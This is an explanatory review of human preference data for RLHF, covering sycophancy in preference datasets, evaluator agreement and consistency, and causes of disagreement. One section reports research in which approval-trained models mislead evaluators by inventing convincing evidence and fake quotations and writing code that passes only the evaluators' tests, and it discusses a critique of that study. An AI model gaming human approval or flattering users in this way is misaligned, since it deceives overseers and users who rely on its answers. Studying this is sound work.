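In HH-RLHF, much of the preference for agreement occurs where agreement is appropriate. Chatbot Arena is more worrying, because the preference is strongest for moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid. But across all kinds of claim, inappropriate agreement made little difference to which reply was preferred. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred reply was the only one to agree inappropriately in 10.9% of pairs, and the other reply was the only one to do so in 8.8%. The difference was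 similar in HH-RLHF and close to zero in Community Alignment.

In Community Alignment's English-language data, the chosen reply was more agreeable than an alternative in 16.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 15.7%. These pairs are more informative than the full sets of four replies, in which the chosen reply was uniquely the most agreeable 4.8% of the time. Many sets have no single most agreeable reply, so the 4.8% can't be compared with the 25% expected from random choice.

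Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute the differences between the datasets partly to the evaluators' tasks. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on answers to their own questions. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers had to choose as if they had written the requests, while Community Alignment was designed to collect different values in five countries. The conversations also differ in content, with about 92% of the HH-RLHF examples containing a factual claim, compared with 59% in Community Alignment, where claims about oneself are much more common. Chatbot Arena has the largest share of users who seem unreceptive to disagreement, and the preference for validation was stronger in conversations with such users.

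How the candidate replies are generated may also matter. Chatbot Arena usually compares two different models, while one Llama model wrote all the replies in Community Alignment. That could explain why so many of its pairs are equally agreeable, though the study didn't test this. A near-zero average can also hide opposite effects. Among American evaluators in Community Alignment, the gap was +10.1 points for invalid factual claims and −14.2 for contested claims about oneself, although each figure comes from fewer than 400 pairs.

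These results depend on how a language model graded validity and agreeableness. When the team repeated the grading with two other models, the grades from any two of the three matched on which reply was more agreeable, or that neither was, in only 54% to 61% of pairs. The overall gap was positive in every dataset with all three models, so its direction is more trustworthy than its size.

People may be more susceptible to sycophancy when the belief is their own. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarizes studies in which users rated sycophantic replies as higher quality, were more willing to use the models again, and considered them less biased. Sharma's crowdworkers, by contrast, were judging someone else's misconception. The large gap on invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where users evaluate replies to their own prompts, is consistent with this explanation.

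### Can training make a model more convincing but no more correct?

If evaluators miss errors that sound right, a policy could learn to write such errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) looked for this in two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests.

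The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena and once with one based on people's judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming. They noticed that evaluators mostly ran a few simple tests, so they instead rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem.

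| Task and source of reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

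The models' correctness barely changed. In the reading task, the trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics in made-up quotations. In the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read but still passed the evaluators' own tests. The evaluators weren't careless, since they earned more for correct judgements and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

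In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of this. In the task-specific reading set-up, the reward model received the question and the two possible answers but not the passage, so its scores could not reflect whether an argument matched the text. When they corrected the problems in one of the three set-ups and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claim.

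This seriously weakens the paper as evidence about ordinary RLHF. But the bugs were in the training, and don't by themselves cast doubt on the measurements of the human evaluators, who did accept more wrong answers from these models. A reward model without the passage resembles an evaluator who never opens the source, and training on its scores produced convincing errors. Wen and colleagues also report that models trained on actual correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general claim that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but how often a properly built system misleads people remains uncertain.

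The programming result is also limited because its reward came from a substitute for human judgement. That substitute rewarded programs for passing only the easiest tests, which is likely to encourage programs that fail the hard ones. Its correlation with people's judgements was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one person and another, so the choice was defensible. But a developer who can write a full set of tests would do better to use them.

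### What helps evaluators check facts?

Showing evaluators the source beside the answer should help them spot errors, and the comparison between crowdworkers and researchers gives some support for this. For texts without a tone instruction, crowdworkers reported about a third as many inconsistencies with the request as the researchers found, but only about a fifth as many factual errors. They could check for inconsistencies using material on the page, but had to search to check facts. However, the two kinds of error differ in other ways, and the samples are small.

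Access to the source isn't enough for evaluators to judge answers accurately. In the reading task, they had the whole passage and still misjudged more than 40% of answers before any reinforcement learning, when guessing would have been wrong 50% of the time. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people can't read carefully in the three minutes allowed. Pointing evaluators to the relevant lines would save time, but the models picked out real lines that seemed to support wrong answers. Software could catch invented quotations by searching the passage, but someone would still have to decide whether a real quotation supports the answer.

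Another approach is to split an answer into claims and check them one at a time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' automatic grader does this with the user's claims instead. It matched the majority judgement of three of the researchers on 275 of 299 examples (92%). This supports the method for automatic grading but doesn't show that people make fewer mistakes when they work claim by claim. Wen and colleagues list related aids, such as critiques written by a language model, automatically generated tests, and debates between models. They point out that most studies of these aids haven't tried them on subtle, misleading errors.

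Experts probably help, but it is hard to say how much. Hosking and colleagues found nearly five times as many factual errors as their crowdworkers did in texts without a tone instruction. The researchers may have known more, taken more time or looked harder, and we can't tell from the study which mattered. Expertise has limits when time is short. The evaluators in the programming task were computer science and electronic engineering students with Python experience, yet they accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs.

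The remaining option is to ask about factuality separately. Hosking and colleagues also collected overall scores from the people who had just checked for errors. These scores correlated more strongly with almost every type of error than scores from people who hadn't seen the checklist. Checking first seems to make errors count for more in the overall judgement. But people can still miss errors, and the test with answers to a different prompt showed how easily a general impression affects the labels.

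Franzone and colleagues took separate labels further for legal questions, with language models instead of people as judges. Each of the 2,400 replies was to a question paired with a set of retrieved passages, and some sets lacked the evidence needed to answer. The judge labeled whether the reply attempted an answer, whether the passages supported it, whether it was correct, and whether it was complete. A fixed rule then compared replies on these labels in order, and the first difference decided the preference. If the passages lacked the evidence, a reply with no attempted answer ranked above any reply with one. Of 3,600 comparisons, 1,220 produced a preference and the rest were ties.

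Training on these comparisons and similar general ones improved models' accuracy at picking the better legal reply by up to 25.6 percentage points. The best results came after the team balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected replies so that models couldn't rely on length. Some of what the models learned also carried over to US legal questions, although most of the legal data concerned criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. A model can therefore learn to judge whether a source supports an answer if the comparisons are about that question. No one has yet tested whether human evaluators could supply equally good labels at a reasonable cost. The method also needs a source to check against, which many open questions lack.

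## How consistent are human rankings?

Evaluators can all make the same mistake, so consistent rankings aren't necessarily accurate. But inconsistent rankings are a problem even when nobody can say which one is right, because they give a reward model contradictory comparisons to learn from. For the four drain answers, "consistent" could mean any of four things:

- Two people put the answers in the same order.
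- One person ranks them again next week and gets the same order.
- Scoring each answer separately gives the same order as choosing between pairs.
- The choices someone makes between pairs fit into a single order, without a cycle.

Each of these needs its own test, and rankings can pass one while failing another.

### Do two people agree?

Most papers report an agreement rate, which is the share of items on which two evaluators give the same judgement. Rates from different formats aren't directly comparable, because guessing produces more agreement in some formats than in others. Two people who choose at random agree on half of all pairs, but if they pick a favourite from four completions at random, they agree only a quarter of the time. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

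$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement of 73% on pairs gives a kappa of 0.46, and 60% on a choice of four gives 0.47. The two groups agree about equally well, although their raw rates are 13 points apart.

Correcting for chance agreement matters even more when people use one label most of the time. If two people each call 90% of completions safe, they will agree on 82% by chance, because both say "safe" for 81% and both say "unsafe" for 1%. An agreement rate of 86% then gives a kappa of only 0.22.

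Most published agreement rates for text are several years old. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent figures, but for traditional Chinese paintings. Fifteen specialists, five for each of three categories, compared pairs of paintings and could call a tie. All five agreed on 42.4% of the pairs, and at least four agreed on 65.6%, which implies that two experts agreed 63% to 70% of the time on average.

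| Study | Judgement | Who was compared | Agreement | Chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Best of four texts | Researchers | about 60% | 25% | 0.47 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Better of two summaries | Researchers | about 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Better of two replies | Contractors who supplied training data | 72.6% | 50% | 0.45 |
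| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Better of two replies | Other contractors | 77.3% | 50% | 0.55 |
| Dai and colleagues, 2023 | More useful of two replies | Crowdworkers | 69.0% | 50% | 0.38 |
| Dai and colleagues, 2023 | Safer of two replies | Crowdworkers | 66.5% | 50% | 0.33 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2026 | Better of two paintings, or a tie | Art experts | 63–70% | varies | 0.37 |

The values of kappa for text assume that evaluators didn't call ties, which would change the rate expected by chance.

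Agreement in all these studies is well above chance but well short of perfect, and it depends on the material. In the summarization work, agreement ranged from about 65% (a kappa of 0.30) for hard comparisons and less skilled evaluators to about 85% (a kappa of 0.70) for easy comparisons and the most skilled evaluators. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, reports agreement of 70% on usefulness and 86% on safety, while Dai and colleagues found slightly less agreement on safety than on usefulness. We can therefore learn little about the evaluators from an agreement rate without also knowing how different the completions were.

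Comparisons can yield a reliable overall ranking even when agreement on single pairs is low. When Zhao and colleagues combined each expert's choices into a ranking of 50 paintings, the five rankings closely resembled each other, with a Kendall's W of 0.80 (0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings). Each expert had judged 612 pairs per category and criterion, so many of the errors on single pairs cancelled out. Errors don't cancel this way when an evaluator ranks four completions only once.

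### Does one person repeat the same judgement?

Two evaluators may disagree because they have different preferences, or because one of them judged differently that day than they usually would. Asking the same person to rank the completions again helps to separate these explanations.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of how consistently people judge the same replies. Participants compared pairs of replies to requests they had previously made to ChatGPT. Only one reply in each pair drew on stored information about the participant. Participants said which reply they would rather receive and whether it was slightly or much better. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

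| First judgement | Same reply preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The remaining 32% may not all be reversals, since participants could also say the replies were about the same. The sample is also small, so the true overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 79%, and the difference between slight and strong preferences could be due to chance. Still, the team had selected pairs that differed substantially, so near-identical replies can't easily explain why people changed their minds so often.

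These repeat rates limit how well any reward model can do. Suppose each choice matches a person's usual preference with probability $q$. Two separate choices then agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

A repeat rate of 68% corresponds to a $q$ of 0.8. Under this simple assumption, a reward model that perfectly predicted everyone's usual preferences would still predict only 80% of their individual choices. For strong preferences the limit is about 85%, so the paper's own reward model, which predicted 72.8% of them, did better than a comparison with 100% would suggest.

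The Bradley–Terry model allows for this kind of inconsistency. If two scores are 1 apart, $q$ is 73%, so two independent choices would agree only 61% of the time. The model therefore predicts some changed answers on close pairs, and the reward model can still learn the right scores from enough comparisons.

People repeated their own answers 68% of the time, but this figure isn't directly comparable with the 73% agreement between strangers in other studies because the tasks were different. The painting study offers a better comparison because it measured both on similar material. Individual experts gave the same answer to 78.3% to 93.3% of repeated pairs, while agreement between experts was 63% to 70%. This suggests that the experts really did differ in their judgements. But a repeated pair could come back after only ten others, or roughly four minutes, so the experts may have remembered some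 of their answers.

### Is there a preference behind every answer?

The calculation above assumes that people have a usual preference and sometimes depart from it. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that this is often untrue for the value-laden questions that matter most in AI alignment. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly random answers, apparently because many had no opinion but answered anyway.

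The paper sorts annotators' responses into four types and illustrates them with cases from PRISM in which one person scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once.

| Type | What lies behind the answer | Reply being scored | One person's scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, only a task that demands an answer | A polite greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | 25 |
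| Constructed preference | A judgement made on the spot, which depends on what comes to mind | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model | 87, 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or carelessness | A reply that only repeats the user's message | 47, 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real view that may not have settled yet | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 | 1 |

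The researchers would train on genuine preferences even when people disagree, because that disagreement reflects what people value. They would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, and interpret constructed preferences with caution. Artifacts are a reason to fix the task.

The 44 cases can't show how common each type is. The researchers included only repeats whose scores differed by at least 15 points, so they left out everyone who gave a reply the same score twice. They also assigned the types partly by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, which helps explain why all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, were classed as non-attitudes.

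Some of these cases may have other explanations. In PRISM's opening turn, participants might have scored a plain greeting lower when it appeared beside a warmer one, and they never saw the numbers their sliders recorded. Someone who scores the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 may have a mild preference but pay little attention to the task.

#### How common is inconsistency?

Ghafouri and colleagues made a broader estimate by comparing the ratings that the same person gave to similar prompts. They used data from PRISM and from PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They used a language model to measure how similar the prompts were in meaning, and counted two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by 15 points or more.

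| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 240 of 673 (35.7%) |
| Average difference in score | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |
| Inconsistent share for the median person | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The PRISM estimate is hard to interpret because an appendix gives a very different one. There, 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (54.9%) are inconsistent at the same similarity threshold. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The larger count might include different replies to the same prompt, which people can have good reasons to score differently.

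The PluriHarms estimate is probably too high. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers considered only three of these pairs equivalent. In one of the other four, one prompt is about how a school records grades and the other is about what personal details it records. People rated the prompt about personal details 23 points more harmful on average, which seems sensible but would count as inconsistent under the 15-point rule.

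The team corrected for this in a closer analysis. For the three equivalent pairs, it counted only differences of more than 30 points, which occurred in 16.7% of observations. For the other four pairs, it counted cases in which someone rated the less harmful prompt at least 15 points higher, which occurred in 7.9% of observations. Together, these cases make up 11.6% of all observations, about a third of the original figure.

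In the most extreme case, one person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a similar request in different words 0. The researchers attribute such differences to wording, but some people may not have seen the two requests as equivalent. The first mentioned ignoring alarms and the second mentioned maximizing power output, and people rated the first 15 points higher on average.

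All these results concern scores, not choices between completions. If an evaluator's score for a completion drops from 70 to 55, its rank changes only if another completion's score lies between 55 and 70. Results on choices between pairs would be more direct evidence of how consistent rankings are.

#### When 18.6% of the classifications flipped

The researchers then examined whether inconsistent people change a dataset's overall verdicts. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this variation by the amount expected in random groups of the same person's ratings. A low ratio means the person rates prompts on the same theme similarly.

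People with below-median ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the others did. Across people, the ratio had a correlation of −0.65 with the average harm rating. The paper reports that excluding the less consistent people flipped the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. It concludes that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive judgements.

I don't think the ratio supports this conclusion, because it doesn't measure whether people would give the same question the same rating twice. Someone who carefully distinguishes mild privacy questions from serious ones will give varied ratings within that theme and may count as inconsistent, while someone who rates every privacy question as harmful will count as consistent. The second person will also have the higher average rating, so the reported correlation could arise even if both people would give exactly the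 same ratings next week.

The 18.6% is also difficult to trace. In the appendix, the team repeatedly drew five people per prompt and took the majority verdict. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. If the team used 150 prompts, the two counts add up to 18.7% of them, almost exactly the published figure, but leaving out the less consistent people would have changed only about 11%. The appendix doesn't compare these results with those from a randomly chosen half, which would probably change some verdicts too.

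#### Could better statistics solve the problem?

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that a better model of noise could account for this inconsistency. For example, if someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, a reward model can treat that as a weak preference. They accept this approach for many constructed preferences, but argue that it does not distinguish people with real but unstable views from people who have no preference or who respond to irrelevant wording.

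The argument about wording is more convincing than the one about missing preferences. If evaluators have no preference between two greetings, their choices should split about evenly, and a Bradley–Terry model will give both greetings similar scores. Those comparisons waste money but don't bias the reward model. Wording or display order, however, can push many evaluators toward the same choice, and collecting more data doesn't remove that error.

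The researchers respond to another objection, that inconsistent people are simply inattentive, by noting that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with wording and content. This evidence doesn't rule out brief lapses of attention, which even careful people have. They also found that demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency between people, so developers couldn't easily screen out inconsistent evaluators in advance.

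The researchers answer the objection that repeat judgements cost too much by noting that repeating 5% of the items would add only $250 to a $5,000 project. They also point out that safety training, personalization and evaluation still depend on human judgement, though they consider it possible that human feedback matters less now that developers use automatic rewards.

They concede more to the view that existing methods work well enough, acknowledging that they don't know how common these problems are in other datasets or whether removing inconsistent answers would produce a better reward model. Their results justify checking comparison data for inconsistency, but not assuming that most of it is meaningless.

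### Do scores and choices give the same order?

Psychologists have known since at least 1971 that people may choose one option over another and then give the rejected option a higher number. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) looked for similar reversals in judgements of 500 pairs of replies from Alpaca-7B. One group of 13 crowdworkers scored each reply on its own, from 1 to 7, and another group of 13 chose the better reply in each pair or called the two equal. The researchers combined three people's judgements in each format.

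The formats gave different results for 59.4% of the pairs, according to the paper's table. The text gives 58%, apparently because the human and GPT-3.5 figures were swapped. Most of the disagreement comes from ties rather than direct contradictions.

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats favour the same reply | 27.3% |
| Both give a tie | 13.3% |
| Only the scores give a tie | 27.5% |
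| Only the choices give a tie | 17.5% |
| The formats favour opposite replies | 14.2% |

In 45% of the pairs, one format produced a tie and the other produced a winner. The two formats favored opposite replies in only 14.2% of pairs. When both produced a winner, it was the same reply 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Rounding may have added to the ties. The team rounded average scores to whole numbers in a separate analysis, and if it did the same here, averages of 4.67 and 5.33 would both have become 5 and counted as a tie.

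Different people also gave the scores and the choices, so some of the disagreement would have occurred even with a single format. Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth person's choice with the majority choice of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Under the same rule, the scores and choices in the table agree 63.1% of the time. Chance would give roughly 55% in either case. The two formats therefore agreed poorly, but not noticeably worse than people using the same format.

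The format may still matter, though. Combining three people's judgements should reduce noise, so the combined scores and choices should agree with each other more often than a single person agrees with a group. When GPT-3.5 judged in both formats, its scores and choices disagreed in 58% of 42,000 comparisons, even though the same model made both. GPT-4's disagreed in 50% of comparisons in a smaller test.

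The team thinks people pay attention to different qualities when they score replies than when they choose between them, but the evidence is mixed and comes from a few cases with written explanations. According to the paper's abstract, people scored dense replies higher but preferred accuracy when choosing. In one of the examples, however, the people who chose between replies liked the denser one, and those who gave scores penalized it. There is better evidence that scores and choices conflicted more often when the replies had similar scores.

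The choice of format can also affect which model appears better. The researchers trained two reward models on GPT-3.5's judgements, one on scores and the other on choices. For each request, they had Alpaca write 64 replies and kept the one each reward model scored highest. Human evaluators then compared these replies with those of an older OpenAI model.

| Reward model learned from | Improvement over Alpaca when people choose | Improvement when people give scores |
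|---|---|---|
| Scores | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Choices | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

Evaluators who chose between replies found training on choices twice as effective as training on scores, while those who scored replies favoured training on scores by only 0.7 points. That gap is too small to show that each format favours its own kind of training, but a developer who tested in only one format could still reach the wrong conclusion.

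Comparing agreement between formats is more reliable when the same people use both. In Zhao and colleagues' study, five experts scored every painting, then began comparing pairs after a two-day break. The team converted the scores into choices on the same pairs so that the formats could be compared fairly. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.37 for the direct choices and 0.31 for the converted scores. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when choosing directly and 28.7% when their scores were converted. The experts used the scale differently, and some gave the highest or lowest score far more often than others.

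Higher agreement doesn't prove that choices measure quality better. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had language models judge pairs of replies, then rewrote the losing reply to sound more confident, complicated or flattering without changing its facts. This reversed about 35% of the choices but only about 9% of the preferences derived from scores. Although the judges weren't people, the result shows how a format could increase agreement by drawing everyone's attention to the same irrelevant difference.

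### Do someone's choices fit together?

A full ranking can't contain a cycle, so the six comparisons derived from a ranking of four completions always look consistent, however unsure the evaluator was. To find cycles, researchers have to ask evaluators to compare each pair separately.

The painting experts did judge pairs separately. Depending on the expert, between 0.10% and 4.47% of the sets of three paintings produced inconsistent choices. Random choices without ties would be inconsistent in 25% of sets. The paintings came from good, medium and poor groups, so many of the comparisons were probably easy. The rate might be higher for four similar completions from one model.

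Someone whose preferences aren't circular can still produce a few cycles by sometimes choosing the weaker completion. Suppose three completions have scores of 2, 1 and 0. If someone judges each pair independently, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts a cycle about 13% of the time. With scores of 4, 2 and 0, it predicts one about 3% of the time. The experts' results fit this noise. To show that someone's preferences are circular, researchers would need to find that the person repeats the same cycle more often than noise can explain.

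For text, Tripathi and colleagues measured cycles in AI judges. The smaller of two Llama 3 models produced cycles in 10.8% of samples and the larger in 7.6%. These rates are also within the range that noise could produce, and they don't measure how often people's choices form cycles.

#### Does the display matter?

Two other sources of inconsistency can affect even a perfectly orderly ranking. One is the order in which the completions appear. Bansal and colleagues had GPT-3.5 choose between each pair of replies twice, with the order reversed the second time, and recorded a tie if its choice changed, which happened in 47.1% of comparisons. GPT-3.5's reported ties therefore largely reflect its sensitivity to order, whereas the human evaluators could say directly that two replies were equal.

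This result can't be applied to people, who may reread both replies before deciding. Ghafouri and colleagues cite older psychological research in which the order of information and the presence of irrelevant options affected people's judgements, but those experiments didn't involve ranking completions. A developer can measure the effect of order by showing some evaluators the same pair reversed.

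The other source of inconsistency is the rest of the candidate set. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the odds of preferring A to B don't depend on which other completions are in the set. Tripathi and colleagues tested this by having Llama 3 models rank A, B and C, then A, B and D. They counted how often replacing C with D reversed the order of A and B.

| AI judge | A and B shown first | Replaced completion shown first |
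|---|---|---|
| Smaller Llama 3 model | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Larger Llama 3 model | 7.1% | 13.5% |

Reversals were more common when the replaced completion came first, so its position seems to have mattered as well as its content. The test replaced a completion rather than adding one, so it can't show what happens when a developer moves from three candidates to four. It also has no reversal rate for evaluators ranking the same set twice, so it can't show how many reversals came from replacing the completion and how many would have happened anyway.

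## Why do different evaluators disagree?

Two evaluators can disagree about a pair of completions even if each would make the same choice again next week. One of them may have missed an error. They may also have understood the request differently, have different tastes, or hold different views about what a model should agree to do. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found examples of all four in comparison data.

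| Cause | Request | One completion | The other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Is there an efficient algorithm for finding a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n? | Yes, Pollard's rho algorithm | Yes, the sieve of Eratosthenes |
| Ambiguous request | Pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a kind of database) | Introduces itself as a server and describes its strengths | Shows a server's command prompt |
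| Taste | Is a gold or a silver necklace better for a gift? | 356 words with a numbered list of factors | 53 words |
| Values | What are some acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet? | Rejects physical discipline | Lists some ways |

Neither algorithm in the first row finds a generator. Pollard's rho factors numbers, which can help with the task, while the sieve only lists primes. An evaluator who doesn't know this will probably choose whichever explanation looks better. Evaluators comparing the necklaces have no such fact to look up.

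A split vote looks the same in all four cases. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of a hate-speech dataset with three annotators per post, acknowledges that a 2–1 split could mean that one person misread the post. With more votes, one person's mistake hardly affects the result. In the safety dataset DICES-990, which *SimBench* (2025) describes, 173 people from the United States and India gave an average of 72 responses per question. But even a 36–36 split wouldn't show whether people held different values or had read an ambiguous sentence in two ways.

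Changing one thing and asking the evaluators again would give better evidence of why they disagree. If the dissenters change their ranking when someone points out an error, they had made a mistake. If everyone agrees once the user adds "reply only with what the server would print", the request was ambiguous. A person's tastes should be consistent across prompts, so someone who prefers the short reply to a question about necklaces should also tend to prefer short replies to questions about drains. A difference in values should remain even after evaluators get better information and a clearer request. For example, two people can agree about what physical discipline does to a dog and still disagree about whether a model should list methods.

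Comparison datasets rarely include such follow-ups. Researchers usually have to guess the cause from the completions and the votes.

### How common is each cause?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual votes behind two datasets that had been released with only merged labels. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs and marked their preference as slight or significant. In Nvidia's HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs, three to five people scored each response separately. The team treated a one-point difference between two scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

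The team counted a pair as contested if people favoured different responses and at least one person had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were contested.

Ordinary mistakes could produce a lot of contested pairs, so these shares don't prove that people want different things. Suppose all evaluators had the same preferences but each picked the better reply only 84% of the time. Any two would then agree on 73% of pairs, as in several of the agreement studies, but four would be unanimous on only half the pairs.

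To learn why evaluators disagreed, the researchers read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes. Three of the researchers then labeled another 50 pairs from each dataset and could assign several causes to a pair.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
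| Aesthetic taste, as in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One reply complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the replies | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Even if evaluators favour longer replies on average, individuals often disagree about how much detail is right. HelpSteer2 probably has two zeros because its requests didn't focus on safety. All its annotators lived in the United States, so it can't show how people in different countries disagree.

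Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, with complexity, length, ambiguity and similar factors influencing more than 75% of cases. The categories seem right, but the shares are less certain because the researchers didn't ask the evaluators for their reasons. Almost any two replies differ in length or format, so a reader can usually attribute a disagreement to taste, but can't tell from the text whether an evaluator was inattentive. The "errors" category covers faults in the replies, which evaluators may miss or judge with different severity. It doesn't count cases where evaluators misread a reply or clicked the wrong button. The three researchers also agreed only moderately on the exact set of causes for each pair, with a kappa of about 0.6.

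### What should a reward model learn from a split?

Suppose a share $p$ of evaluators prefers completion A to completion B, and $g$ is the gap between their scores. If training includes everyone's choice, the average Bradley–Terry loss is

$$L(g) = -p\log\sigma(g) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-g)$$

The slope of this loss is $\sigma(g) - p$. The loss is therefore lowest when the predicted probability $\sigma(g)$ equals the actual share $p$, which gives

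$$g = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The best gap is 0 when people split 50–50, 1.1 when three out of four prefer A, and 2.2 when nine out of ten do.

A majority label doesn't record how evaluators split, so the reward model learns from a 3–1 vote as if $p$, the probability that an evaluator prefers the winning completion, were 1. With $p = 1$, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two completions' scores grows, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

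Training data rarely repeats the same pair many times, and a reward model learns mostly from patterns across similar pairs. Using one randomly chosen evaluator per pair can therefore preserve a split in preferences across the dataset. If each person has a 60% chance of preferring the longer reply, about 60% of single votes will favour it. Taking a majority vote of five people would exaggerate this preference, favouring the longer reply in 68% of pairs and raising the best-fitting reward gap from 0.41 to 0.77.

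### What reward models did with contested pairs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, some on majority labels and some on every evaluator's label. The table shows the average probability each model assigned to the response it scored higher, across about 500 test pairs per dataset.

| Type of pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
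|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Most people called a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Contested | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Contested, with significant preferences on both sides | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

In MultiPref, training on all labels made the model less confident, but by about as much on agreed pairs as on contested ones. The resulting probabilities were 66.9% for agreed pairs and 66.3% for contested pairs, which correspond to reward gaps of about 0.70 and 0.68. The model had learned that people often disagree, but not which pairs they disagree on. In HelpSteer2, contested pairs got somewhat smaller gaps, though the difference in probability was only four percentage points when the model was trained on all labels.

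When evaluators split 3–1 on a pair, the reward model should predict 75% for the majority's choice, not 50%, so an average of 66% on contested pairs may be about right. The more worrying result is that the average was no higher on pairs where evaluators agreed. Neither average can fall below 50%, because each uses the probability the model gives to the completion it scores higher, so even random differences between scores would raise it.

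A second test avoids some of these problems. It takes one pair with strongly opposed preferences and one on which people agreed, and treats the pair with the smaller gap between its two scores as the contested one. With the Bradley–Terry models, this choice would be right only 44% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. Models that predict a range of opinions instead of a single score did better.

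Even a perfect Bradley–Terry model couldn't fully solve this, because it would give a score gap of 0 both to two replies that everyone finds equally good and to two replies that half the evaluators love and the other half hate.

AI judges also tended to pick a winner even when human annotators disagreed. In MultiPref, the judge in the study picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs annotators disagreed on and 73.1% of the pairs they agreed on. In HelpSteer2, the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%. When people disagreed about whether a model should comply or refuse, the judge chose the reply that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A model designed to refuse whenever some users would object could therefore score poorly.

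### Can several answers be acceptable?

Evaluators who have to choose a winner can't say that two answers are both fine. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction in a study of 20 people in Malaysia. Its example of the problem is the date of the country's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Either date can be reasonable, depending on what the question means.

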